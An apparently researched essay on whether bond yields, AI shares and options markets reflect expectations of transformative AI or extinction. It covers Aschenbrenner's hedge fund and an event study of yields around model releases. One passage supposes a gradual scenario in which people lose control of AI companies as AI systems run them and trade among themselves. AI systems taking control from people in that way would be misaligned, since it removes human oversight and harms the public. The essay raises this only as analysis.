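Now suppose the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the day of arrival will get $100 that she cannot use, so it is worth nothing to her. An owner on the previous day can keep it, which gains her nothing, or offer it to that last owner, who will pay nothing. If V(n) is the machine's value n days before the arrival, then

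V(0) = 0 and V(n) = V(n − 1), so V(n) = 0 for every n.

This holds even if the date of extinction is uncertain, because somebody will be the last owner whenever it comes. A buyer who pays more than zero must be counting on selling to a later buyer who hasn't worked this out.

Jakob infers that betting on higher interest rates isn't really betting on AI. The bet pays only if most consumers foresee transformative AI early enough and respond by saving less, rather than saving more because they fear losing their jobs.

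The induction proves less than it seems to, because a 30-year bond is also a machine of this kind. If money will be useless before the bond matures, its last owner gets nothing from it. If every trader knew this, the bond would be worthless today and its yield would be enormous, which is what Chow and colleagues predict. The price stays up in Jakob's story because most traders don't know this, so they expect the bond to pay and will buy it at full price. His conclusion therefore depends on few people knowing, and on those few being able to gain little before the rest find out.

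Caleb Maresca replied under the post that if money keeps some value after the AI arrives, the induction gives the opposite result. Suppose consumers cut their saving one day before the arrival, and rates jump. Traders who know this will bet on the jump two days before, which moves rates then, so other traders will bet three days before, and so on back to the present. Jakob answered that traders could lose most of their incentive even if money did not become completely worthless. He added that his critics' position was inconsistent, since people who still wanted money afterwards would have no reason to stop saving now.

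Expecting rapid growth can, to some extent, give people reason both to save less and to bet on that growth. After ten years of 30% annual growth, people would consume almost 14 times as much as today. With γ equal to 1 in the Ramsey rule, an extra dollar would then be worth about 7 cents to them in today's terms. That is low enough to discourage saving, but a bet sure to return $20 for every dollar staked would still be worth making. With γ equal to 2, the extra dollar would be worth about half a cent, and the bet would have to return $190. If the bet paid off only after extinction, no return would be large enough to make it worthwhile.

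### Too few people to move interest rates

Someone who foresees extinction can still act on that belief by spending her money while it is useful, and Jakob expects savvy investors to do so. But there are too few of them to move interest rates. He puts annual saving at between a quarter and a third of world output, or at least $25 trillion. If ten million well-off people each saved $20,000 a year less, total saving would fall by $200 billion, or less than 1%. Jakob estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before rates moved. He compares rates to an opinion poll of the upper middle class in America and Europe, which would make them a poor measure of what the best-informed investors believe.

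A few well-informed traders can move the price of a company's shares because success makes them richer. As Marcel D, another commenter, explained under Jakob's post, they put their profits into larger bets, and people who notice their success copy them. People who foresee extinction and spend their savings instead become poorer, so they have less influence on prices. A bond trader who expects to die within five years may well resign and live on her savings, and her opinion then no longer affects bond prices.

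It isn't clear that people who expect extinction spend more. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, retells a story by the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer scientist who put the chance of human extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement, the scientist dodged the question. The essay attributes such behaviour mainly to convention, because society has a standard life plan for people who expect to grow old but none for people who don't, and abandoning the standard plan makes a person look unserious. It adds that even people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. This seems to conflict with the finding that carriers of the Huntington's gene are less likely to finish college, although skipping a degree is easier than running down a pension.

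People who expect extinction also gain little by spending their savings sooner. A woman with $3 million to spread over 50 years can spend $60,000 a year. If she sees a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years, γ is 1 and her savings earn no interest, her best plan is to spend about $109,000 a year for the first five years and, if she survives, $55,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth as much to her as spending 3% more in every year of the old one. Yet her savings would have to double over the five years, earning about 15% a year, before she stopped wanting to bring her spending forward. Even a huge gap between her beliefs and market interest rates therefore gives her only a weak reason to act, which fees, habit or embarrassment could easily outweigh.

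### Borrowing against the end of the world

Borrowing seems to let a person gain from foreseeing extinction even if nobody else comes to agree. If she expects the world to end before her loan falls due, she already has her gain in cash. Chow and colleagues stress that this works even if the market never corrects interest rates, and they suggest that worried donors borrow to pay for AI safety research, which they call "impatient philanthropy".

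Yudkowsky replied that he would not recommend it until the end was blatantly nearer and long-term loans were available, and then only if there was something useful to do with the money. The main obstacle is the lack of such loans. Another commenter observed that lenders will not give ordinary people unsecured loans to spend as they like, with most of the repayment due 15 or more years later, because most people who wanted such a loan would default. Some student loans come close, and the economist Bryan Caplan in effect lent Yudkowsky money on these terms as a bet, but only $100. Commercial lenders want regular payments and collateral, and borrowers can pledge only what they already own.

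A mortgage shows how much extra someone could spend within those limits. Someone who owns her house outright and borrows $400,000 against it for 30 years at 7% pays about $2,660 a month. If the world ends after five years, she will have repaid about $160,000 and had $240,000 more to spend than without the loan. If it doesn't, she still owes $377,000, to be repaid over 25 years. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, wrote under Jakob's post that investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were drawn to cheap 30-year mortgages, but as a way to raise money to invest.

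So someone can gain from foreseeing extinction, but her borrowing has little effect on market prices. Her loan adds $400,000 to the world's demand for credit, and she cannot repeat it once she has mortgaged the house. If millions of people did the same, lenders would charge higher interest, as the interest-rate argument predicts, but that would require millions of people to share her belief.

### Bondholders who could sell

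People who already own long bonds can sell them and spend the money without borrowing. But the largest owners hold them for reasons that the prospect of extinction does not change. A pension fund needs them to pay its members if humanity survives. Selling would help the members only if the fund could give them the money now, which pension funds generally cannot do. The fund's manager would gain nothing personally from being right about extinction, and might break the law by selling long bonds because she thought the world would probably end before 2045. Banks hold many government bonds because of capital rules.

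Hedge funds have more freedom, but they buy a bond because they expect its price to rise tomorrow or next year. According to a comment under the post by Chow and colleagues, nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, bets the firm's money on where interest rates will be in several years. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's appendix on share prices made a similar point about analysts. Their employers reward them for finding shares that will rise, but no client pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. The reader suggested that the efficient market hypothesis might therefore hold for share prices but fail for interest rates.

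This argument is convincing about extinction but much less so about growth. Funds that trade on next year's interest rates already employ people to forecast growth, inflation and government borrowing. Those people would have a strong incentive to find out if an AI boom were about to push rates up.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

Whether markets could signal extinction depends heavily on what the last years look like. If AI brought several years of very fast growth before it killed anyone, interest rates would probably rise, and traders who had foreseen the growth would profit while they could still spend the money. Chow and colleagues say that anyone who relies on their exception for an overnight extinction must believe in a sudden takeover and also doubt the forces that make markets efficient. That doubt need not be very general, because if Yudkowsky is right, traders could understand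 the danger and still have no motive to trade on it.

Cowen finds it strange to foresee extinction and assume that hardly anyone else will. In August 2026, he responded on Marginal Revolution to a claim on Twitter that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry. He replied that the person making the claim was already worried, and that investors would notice too as cyberattacks and other incidents mounted. He had argued in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that many and perhaps almost all of the bad scenarios include a stage of alarm when bets against the market would pay off. In 2023, Joel Becker had playfully suggested to Jakob placing the bet first and then spreading the news as widely as possible.

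The idea got a small test in September 2026, when people at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors whether they cared. Naveen Sarma of S&P answered "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Two weeks later, Duncan Weldon wrote in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) that talk of extinction had gone mainstream, but that investors were worrying about overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in AI. Long-term Treasury yields rose to a peak in early October, but commentators attributed this to inflation, heavy borrowing and hopes of faster growth.

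Many people heard the warning and hardly anyone seems to have traded on it, as Yudkowsky would expect. But investors who thought the warning was nonsense would have behaved the same way. Shulman's impression in 2023, from reading and talking to investors, was that most of the money in the bond market belonged to people who did not expect AI to advance that fast. If so, disbelief is enough to explain the calm yields, without any failure of incentives.

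Yudkowsky's argument allows for a warning. He argued that even after a clear sign that everyone would probably die within two to four years, the world would not agree that this was true. He contrasts this with an asteroid that everyone could agree was coming. Money would be just as useless after the impact, but traders who spotted the asteroid first could profit when other people accepted the calculations. His result therefore requires both that most traders fail to agree in time and that money is useless afterwards.

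| Event | Do most traders agree beforehand? | Is money useful afterwards? | When can a trader who foresaw it collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank fails without warning | No | Yes | Afterwards |
| An asteroid that astronomers have tracked for two years kills everyone | Yes | No | Beforehand, when others accept the calculations |
| AI brings a sudden boom that makes everyone rich | No | A little | Afterwards, if the bet pays enough |
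| AI speeds up growth for several years, then kills everyone | About the growth only | No | Beforehand, on the growth only |
| AI kills everyone without warning | No | No | Never |

People who expect transformative AI soon usually think several of these outcomes are possible, so whether a bet on higher rates makes sense depends on the probability they give each one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, a 60% chance that it would come with at least two years' notice, and a 50% chance that investors would respond to that notice. Her chance of collecting in time is 15%, just short of the one in six (about 17%) she needs if the $10 stake comes out of her own spending. If she instead thinks investors would respond to the notice 70% of the time, her chance rises to 21%, and the bet is worth making.

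## The case that markets are wrong and investors can profit before the event

Shulman, commenting under Jakob's post in 2023, agreed that interest rates were a poor way to bet on AI but thought there were better ones. People who expected AI sales to grow as models improved had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and from early stakes in the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon, and they were buying AI shares because the returns were better than those from betting on interest rates.

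### Selling before the end

This trade can make money before transformative AI arrives, even if money is useless afterwards. Suppose a chipmaker's share costs $100 because investors expect earnings of $5 a share in three years and will pay 20 times that. Better models come out, customers order more chips, and investors now expect $10. The share rises to $200, and someone who bought early can sell it and spend the money that week. If AI later kills everyone, the new owner bears the loss on the share. Shulman pointed out that AI shares can keep rising even if AI eventually kills or expropriates every shareholder, as long as enough investors expect ownership to keep mattering.

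Unlike Jakob's imaginary machine, a chipmaker earns profits this year and next. A buyer who thinks property rights might survive also has reason to hold its shares for longer, and the investors Shulman knew gave some weight to that possibility. He suggested, for example, that governments trying to build advanced AI would need chips and talent, so they would have reason to promise credibly to repay the people who supplied them. Money would also keep its value for anyone who wanted to give it away. Jakob agreed with all of this and replied that more realistic futures than the two in his argument left room for profitable bets.

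For AI shares to earn more than a normal return for their risk, the market must also have underestimated AI. Shulman believed that it had. Some investors with a lot of money expected very fast progress, but he thought there were too few of them to set the price of chipmakers' shares.

### What each position pays

An investor can bet on higher interest rates by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. At late November 2026 yields, a one-percentage-point rise would cut the price of an ordinary 30-year Treasury by about 13%, which is a big move for a bond but a small one for a chip share. The investor also has to pay the bonds' interest to the lender while she waits.

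Options offer larger gains for a small outlay. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. When the share costs $100, the right to buy it for $150 within two years might cost $10. If the share reaches $300, the option is worth at least $150, or 15 times what it cost. If it only reaches $140, the option expires worthless. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays when the share falls.

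An investor can raise money with a long fixed-rate loan. Unlike a bank that lends against shares, the lender can't demand early repayment just because the investor's shares have fallen. Her investments still need to earn more than the interest, which is harder at 7% than at the rates of 2021.

| Position | Slow progress | Rapid growth | Visible crisis | Sudden extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and chip shares | Loss if investors had expected more | Large gain if shareholders keep the profits | Probably a large loss | Only what the owner sold and spent beforehand |
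| Long-dated call options on AI shares | Loss of the whole cost | Many times the cost | Probably loss of the whole cost | Nothing, unless sold beforehand |
| Bet on higher interest rates | Small loss | Gain if rates rise in time | Unclear, since fear can push rates either way | Nothing, unless closed beforehand |
| Long fixed-rate loan | Cost of the interest | Easy to repay from a higher income | Payments continue while investments fall | The borrower keeps what she spent and never repays the rest |
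| Short sale of shares | Small gain or loss | Loss with no upper limit | Large gain | Nothing |
| Put options on a share index | Loss of the whole cost | Loss of the whole cost | Many times the cost | Nothing |

### The Situational Awareness fund

The best-known attempt to make this trade is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He named it after his 2024 essay predicting very rapid progress in AI. The fund launched that year with about $225 million, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. Its backers included the trading firm Jane Street. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, put the fund at $1.5 billion by October 2025.

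Aschenbrenner bought shares in companies that supplied chips, memory and data centres, and bet against software companies that he expected AI to undercut. In a regulatory filing for the end of March 2026, his fund disclosed positions of $13.68 billion, of which $8.46 billion were put options on nearly every major AI chip company, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares that the options covered, not what the fund paid for them. Such filings leave out short sales and borrowing, so outsiders could not see the positions that later caused much of the fund's losses.

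Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists the fund's earlier returns. Aschenbrenner reported the later ones to his investors.

| Period | Return | Value at the end of $100 invested at the start of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July to September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
| October to December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

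The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. A fund that buys shares with $3 of borrowed money for every $1 of its own loses all its own money if the shares fall 25%. That month traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay, and big memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Some of the software shares that Aschenbrenner had bet against rose. Rival traders worked out what he owned and sold it short, expecting him to have to sell. His banks demanded more collateral, and each sale he made to raise it pushed prices down further.

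On 30 July, the trading firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares for more than 10% below the market price. The fund had lost 67% in a month. It kept its stake in Anthropic, partly because banks don't lend against private shares of that kind and so could not force a sale.

Some of the shares rebounded almost immediately, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reported that Citadel sold the positions at a profit. The episode is some evidence that prices were wrong, but the investor who profited was the one with spare cash, regardless of its views on superintelligence.

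The table overstates what most of the fund's investors earned, because they did not hold it throughout. At the reported returns, the $1.5 billion of October 2025 would have grown to about $12.6 billion by the end of June 2026. Reports of the fund's size before the crash range from just over $20 billion to $45 billion, so at least $7 billion probably came from later investors and their gains. An investor who joined at the start of July had a third of their money left a month later.

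Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter dated 24 November that his fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. It manages more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, and Aschenbrenner has discussed borrowing again. He promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

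### How much the record proves

Buying an AI share can be very profitable even if its price was right. Suppose investors in 2023 saw a 20% chance that a chipmaker would be worth $500 a share within a few years, and an 80% chance that it would be worth $50. Ignoring interest and risk, the share should have cost $140. If it then rose to $500, everyone who bought at $140 would have more than tripled their money, whatever their reason for buying. Their profits wouldn't show that 20% was too low, because a single rise to $500 could have happened whether the true chance was 20% or higher.

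The fund's borrowing makes its returns still harder to interpret. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, took the 439% as a sign of luck and excessive risk. He used a formula that the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly worked out in 1956. If a fund holds f dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, and those shares beat cash by m a year on average with volatility s (a measure of how widely returns vary), then its typical growth rate above cash is

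f × m − f² × s² / 2.

The first term rises in proportion to f, but the second rises with the square of f, so beyond a certain point borrowing more makes the fund grow more slowly. Brown generously assumed that m was 40% and s was 50%. Growth is then highest when f is 1.6, and a typical fund grows 17% in half a year. When f is 3.2, the growth rate is zero. When f is 4, meaning the fund borrows $3 for every $1 of its own, a typical fund loses about a third of its value each year even though it is right about the shares.

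Brown calculated that a fund with the ideal amount of borrowing would gain 439% in a half-year less than once a century. With much heavier borrowing (f at 4) and Brown's other assumptions, the chance rises to about 9% in any half-year. A fund that took the same risk with no advantage (m of zero) would have a chance of about 3%. If one in a hundred managers taking this risk had that enormous advantage and the rest had none, only about three in a hundred of those who reported a gain this large would have it.

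Brown notes that many South Korean households had borrowed to buy shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The country's main share index more than doubled in the year to 22 June 2026 and then lost about a third of its value. These households made and lost money on much the same trade as Aschenbrenner without needing a theory of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's published forecasts are better evidence of skill than his returns. In 2024 he predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027 and that traditional software companies would struggle. The journalist Stephen Witt, whom Varun quotes, judged that these and several other predictions had come true. That record is impressive, but the predictions all depended on AI improving quickly, so they are closer to one success than to several.

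Aschenbrenner's latest letter makes forecasts that are easier to check. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) that he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and professional investors mostly expected it to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner argues that share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 times a normal year's AI progress. If he is right about revenue, investors will have to raise their forecasts several-fold during 2027, and his Anthropic stake, already up about 14.8 times since early 2025, should gain well before the superintelligence he expects in 2028.

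Even a correct revenue forecast would not be enough to determine which shares to own. In 2024 his view of AI was a reason to buy chipmakers, but he now expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors.

### Cowen's challenge

Buying AI shares is a bet that AI will be important, whether or not it is deadly. Cowen has spent two years asking people who predict catastrophe why they don't bet on that as well. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he suggested that they short some markets or bet on volatility, which would make them money if prices swung sharply in either direction. He added that if they expected to die soon afterwards, they could send the winnings to Somalia.

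Some people worried about AI risk had told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise. He answered that they were predicting their arguments would never persuade anyone else who trades. He asked why they were already convinced if twenty more years of evidence wouldn't convince others.

The question is fair to someone who expects decades of steadily worsening signs, but less fair to someone who expects AI to gain dangerous abilities within a few years and hide them, since she isn't predicting twenty years of evidence. Her arguments might also spread without moving prices, as in Yudkowsky's story of the bond traders. Still, some evidence suggests that warnings can affect share prices. In September 2026, after a young researcher resigned from an AI company, *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026) described a global panic and linked to a report that AI warnings had pushed down Nasdaq futures,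 which are contracts on an index dominated by technology shares.

By August 2026 Cowen had a more specific proposal, which he described on Marginal Revolution. Someone worried about AI risk could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only after a severe fall in share prices, and keep the rest of her money in shares. If the fall never came, she could think of the options as a mistaken insurance policy. He dismissed owning AI shares as "easy bets", because shares usually earn a normal return even for owners whose theories are wrong.

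### Which replies hold

People worried about an AI catastrophe often answer that they don't know when it will come, which is a good reason not to sell shares short. A trader who shorts a share at $100 and watches it climb to $400 has lost $300, and her broker may close the position before the crash that proves her right. Rohit makes this point on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, but still suggests buying long-dated puts and replacing them as they expire. That strategy doesn't require predicting a date, and the buyer can't lose more than the options cost.

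Waiting for the event is still expensive. Brown and the investor Richard Dewey studied the people who bet against American subprime mortgages from 2005 to 2008, and found that predicting the crash was the easy part. The traders paid to hold their positions for years and depended on banks that might fail before paying them. One trader, Michael Burry, nearly had to give up the trade when his investors revolted. Bets on volatility have also been expensive. One fund that holds medium-term volatility contracts lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and the Covid panic only brought it back to its level of about three and a half years earlier.

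Whether put options are worth their cost depends on how much an investor thinks AI adds to the risk of a crash. Suppose a share index stands at $100 and a put, the right to sell it for $70 within a year, costs $1. If the index falls to $50, the put pays $20. If crashes of that size happened in 4% of years without AI, each dollar spent on puts would return 80 cents on average, and buyers would accept the loss as the price of insurance. An investor who sees a 15% chance that AI will cause such a crash within ten years adds about 1.6 percentage points to the yearly risk, so she expects $1.12 back for each dollar. If she spends $5,000 a year on puts for ten years, she still has a 56% chance of collecting nothing.

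If catastrophe comes gradually and investors can see it coming, Cowen's proposal is sound and its cost is a weak excuse for not acting on it. Many people pay for insurance that loses money on average, and this insurance would pay out when most of their other investments had collapsed.

Another reply is that AI will make shares rise, perhaps right up to a catastrophe. Cowen quotes the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously and also sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Shorting would lose money if the economy boomed and would be pointless if everyone died. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) adds that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety has mostly been bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" has paid off well. *The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 essay reprinted in *Do negative potential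 effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), states the same conclusion in its title.

This is a strong argument against shorting the market but a weaker one against Cowen's combination of shares and puts. A worried investor who buys new puts each year can base their strike prices on the latest share prices, so a long boom costs her the premiums but her next puts can still protect her. If the index triples to $300 before the crisis, she can by then own the right to sell it at $210.

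The reply does hold for one kind of gradual catastrophe. AI companies might stay very profitable while people slowly lost control of them, with AI systems managing the companies and trading with one another. Share prices could keep rising while most people's lives got worse, so put options would never pay off. An investor who expects this would do better to own shares, for as long as her ownership was still respected.

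Investors cannot benefit from betting on sudden extinction, whatever options they buy, because money will be useless afterwards. Strange Loop Canon's author at first doubted this argument but came to accept it. He concluded that people who can foresee neither the timing nor the course of the disaster have very little to bet on, though he thinks they can still try to persuade others. Chivers's position is therefore consistent if he expects either a boom or sudden extinction, with little chance of a visible crisis in between. Someone with that view should own AI shares and buy no puts, as should an enthusiast who sees no danger.

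## The case that markets already respond to transformative AI

Chow and colleagues, Shulman and Aschenbrenner drew conclusions from the level of market prices, which also depends on inflation, government borrowing and much else. Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, looked instead at how long-term interest rates change when investors receive news about AI. If the yield on a government bond moves when a new AI model comes out, investors presumably think AI matters for more than the profits of AI companies.

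Christensen and Rudebusch found that their estimates of the natural rate fell around AI releases, but they looked at only three days around each one. Andrews and Farboodi looked at a longer period and report, in the July 2026 version of their study, that yields fell around major releases and stayed lower for weeks. The Ramsey rule instead predicts that yields would rise if better models made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

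### Measuring the response to a release

The study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Sixteen of them are in 2025. These four laboratories had most consistently placed models near the top of Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes.

Investors may hear about a model early, and may need time to understand it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, then repeated the analysis with 30 trading days on each side.

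Windows this long overlap. OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models between 12 and 18 November 2025, so a simple average would count any fall in yields that month three times. To avoid this, the authors used the regression

Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t),

where Δy(t) is the change in a yield on day t and ε(t) is the effect of everything else. The sum has one term for each release whose window includes that day, and j is the number of trading days since that release (negative if it is still to come). If a day falls five days after one release and two days before another, the regression splits that day's movement between α(5) and α(−2), using the other releases to judge how much belongs to each. Adding up all the α's from the start of the window to the end gives the total change in the yield per release.

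The method assumes that every release affects yields in the same way and that the effects add up. This is probably not quite true of ChatGPT and GPT-5.1. Andrews and Farboodi accept this but argue that correcting for the overlap imperfectly is better than ignoring it.

### Telling a response from chance

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so the authors used a permutation test to estimate how large a movement chance alone could produce. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and reran the regression 5,000 times. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect. If 50 of the random sets produced a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be about 2%, because the authors double the 1% share to allow for equally large rises. Researchers usually call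 a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%.

This test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, but laboratories may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real dates in place and sliding the history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lines up with the wrong part of the history. If releases matter, the true alignment should produce an unusually large movement. The time-shift test instead assumes that yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, which meant leaving out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

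The authors examined twelve yields (seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS), so one may well look unusual by chance. They therefore compared the most extreme movement among the twelve with the most extreme movement in each trial, which gives a single corrected p-value for each test and window.

### What yields did

On a simple average, Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around a release and were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

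Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by what they seemed to reveal about AI progress, using Metaculus forecasts of when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test and general robotic skills. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier.

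| Releases | Corrected p-value, permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days | Time-shift test, 15 days | Time-shift test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| The 17 around which forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| The 13 around which forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good in the short window and much weaker in the long one. Anyone who picks the better-looking window should double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for all releases in the permutation test and 0.014 for the 17.

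Part of the weakening is noise. If a yield typically moves by 0.06 points a day, unrelated news will shift an average over 30 separate releases by about 0.06 points in the short window and 0.09 in the long one. Most of the response also seems to come within 15 days of the release, so the longer window adds noise but little signal.

Two groups can have similar responses even if only one passes a significance test, so a better check is whether yields fell more when forecasts moved earlier by more. They did in the short window. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of the releases on the two measures, was 0.50 for the ten-year Treasury yield and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value was 0.003. In the long window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, too small to distinguish from zero.

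Yields did not rise when a release disappointed forecasters, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases contained some good news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. However, that forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

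### Other news, early leaks and share prices

With only thirty dates, one bad week can affect the result. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and frightened investors began buying Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis without each possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields always fell around the remaining releases in the group of 17, but the fall was not statistically significant without certain pairs or trios.

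They also controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock market volatility and the tone of news articles, and the falls remained significant for longer bonds. In case laboratories had timed their releases to coincide with other events, the researchers drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. The result for long bonds still held.

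The controls can't account for everything else that might have moved yields. The first versions of the study stopped at the end of 2024 to avoid the tariff announcements and other policy changes of 2025, but more than half the dates in the new version come from that year. The 17 encouraging releases fall into three periods (up to the end of 2023, during 2024 and during 2025), and yields fell around the releases in each one. This supports the result, although each period contains too few releases to prove much alone.

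The timing is harder to explain. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when most investors could not have used the model. Testers, employees and rumours may have spread the news. But Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that a prediction market on the release week of GPT-5 began to move only four days before the release, though he adds that information about the model's quality had been trickling out for months. Leaks would produce an early fall in yields, but the same pattern would appear if laboratories tended to release models while yields were already falling for some other reason.

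The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia showed a clear response to either group of releases. This counts somewhat against the idea that investors were learning about AI, because faster progress should raise Nvidia's expected profits and lower yields should make those profits more valuable. But Nvidia's share price is so volatile that a real response could easily go undetected. If it moves by 3% on a typical day, chance alone will shift an average over 17 separate releases by almost 6% in the long window, so a 5% response would not stand out.

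### The implied change in beliefs

To turn yields into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model in which one typical person stands for all investors. They studied real forward rates, which are the rates investors can fix today for lending between two future dates, here starting ten years ahead. Using the symbols of the Ramsey rule, with Δ for a change, the model gives

change in forward rate ≈ Δδ + γΔg − (γ²/2) × n × Δσ²,

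where δ is the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money stops mattering), g is the growth that AI adds to consumption, σ² measures uncertainty about that growth, and n is the length of the loan in years. Greater uncertainty would lower the rates on longer loans by more, because its effects compound. The authors found no such tilt. Forward rates fell by about the same amount at every length, on average 0.098 points per release.

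If the whole fall came from δ, each release lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from g, and γ is 2, each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. The fall could also have come from both, and a separate comparison of Treasury and TIPS prices suggests that it did not come from δ alone.

Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 2.93 percentage points off the annual probability or 1.47 points off growth. A probability cannot fall below zero, so on the first reading, investors in late 2022 must have put the annual chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% or more, unless other news raised it between releases. That compounds to 26% over ten years. Real rates were then about 1.6%, so on this reading the Ramsey rule would imply a rate of roughly −1.3% in a world without AI. The second reading is about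 as hard to believe, because a 1.47-point drop would remove most of the growth that Americans normally expect.

The 30-year real yield instead rose by more than a percentage point between the end of 2022 and March 2026. If 30 releases really pushed long-term real rates down by almost 3 percentage points, other forces must have pushed them up by about 4. It seems more likely that the estimate is too high, or that news between releases largely reversed the falls. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

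### How the conclusion changed

A year earlier, the same authors had drawn a gloomier conclusion. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 points on average. They wrote that the releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. In October 2025, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote in Project Syndicate that investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth.

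Andrews and Farboodi had not expected yields to fall. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find growth expectations rising. Farboodi suggested that investors feared AI would displace workers and so hold back consumption, or that entrepreneurs would gain at everyone else's expense, but said the two researchers had no specific evidence for either explanation.

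The September 2025 version also reports a result that weakens the case. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large movements in yields around releases, in either direction, because a release might be better or worse than investors had hoped. Instead, the movements were of ordinary size but mostly in one direction. If releases gave investors much information about the future of the economy, yields should have been more volatile than usual around them. Results for 2024 alone were also weaker than those for 2023.

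The implied change in beliefs has varied a good deal between versions. When the whole effect is attributed to δ, the change was 0.132 points per release in the July 2025 version, 0.208 in September 2025 and 0.098 in July 2026. Both the methods and the data changed between versions. The 2025 versions included DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, which is not in the main 2026 sample.

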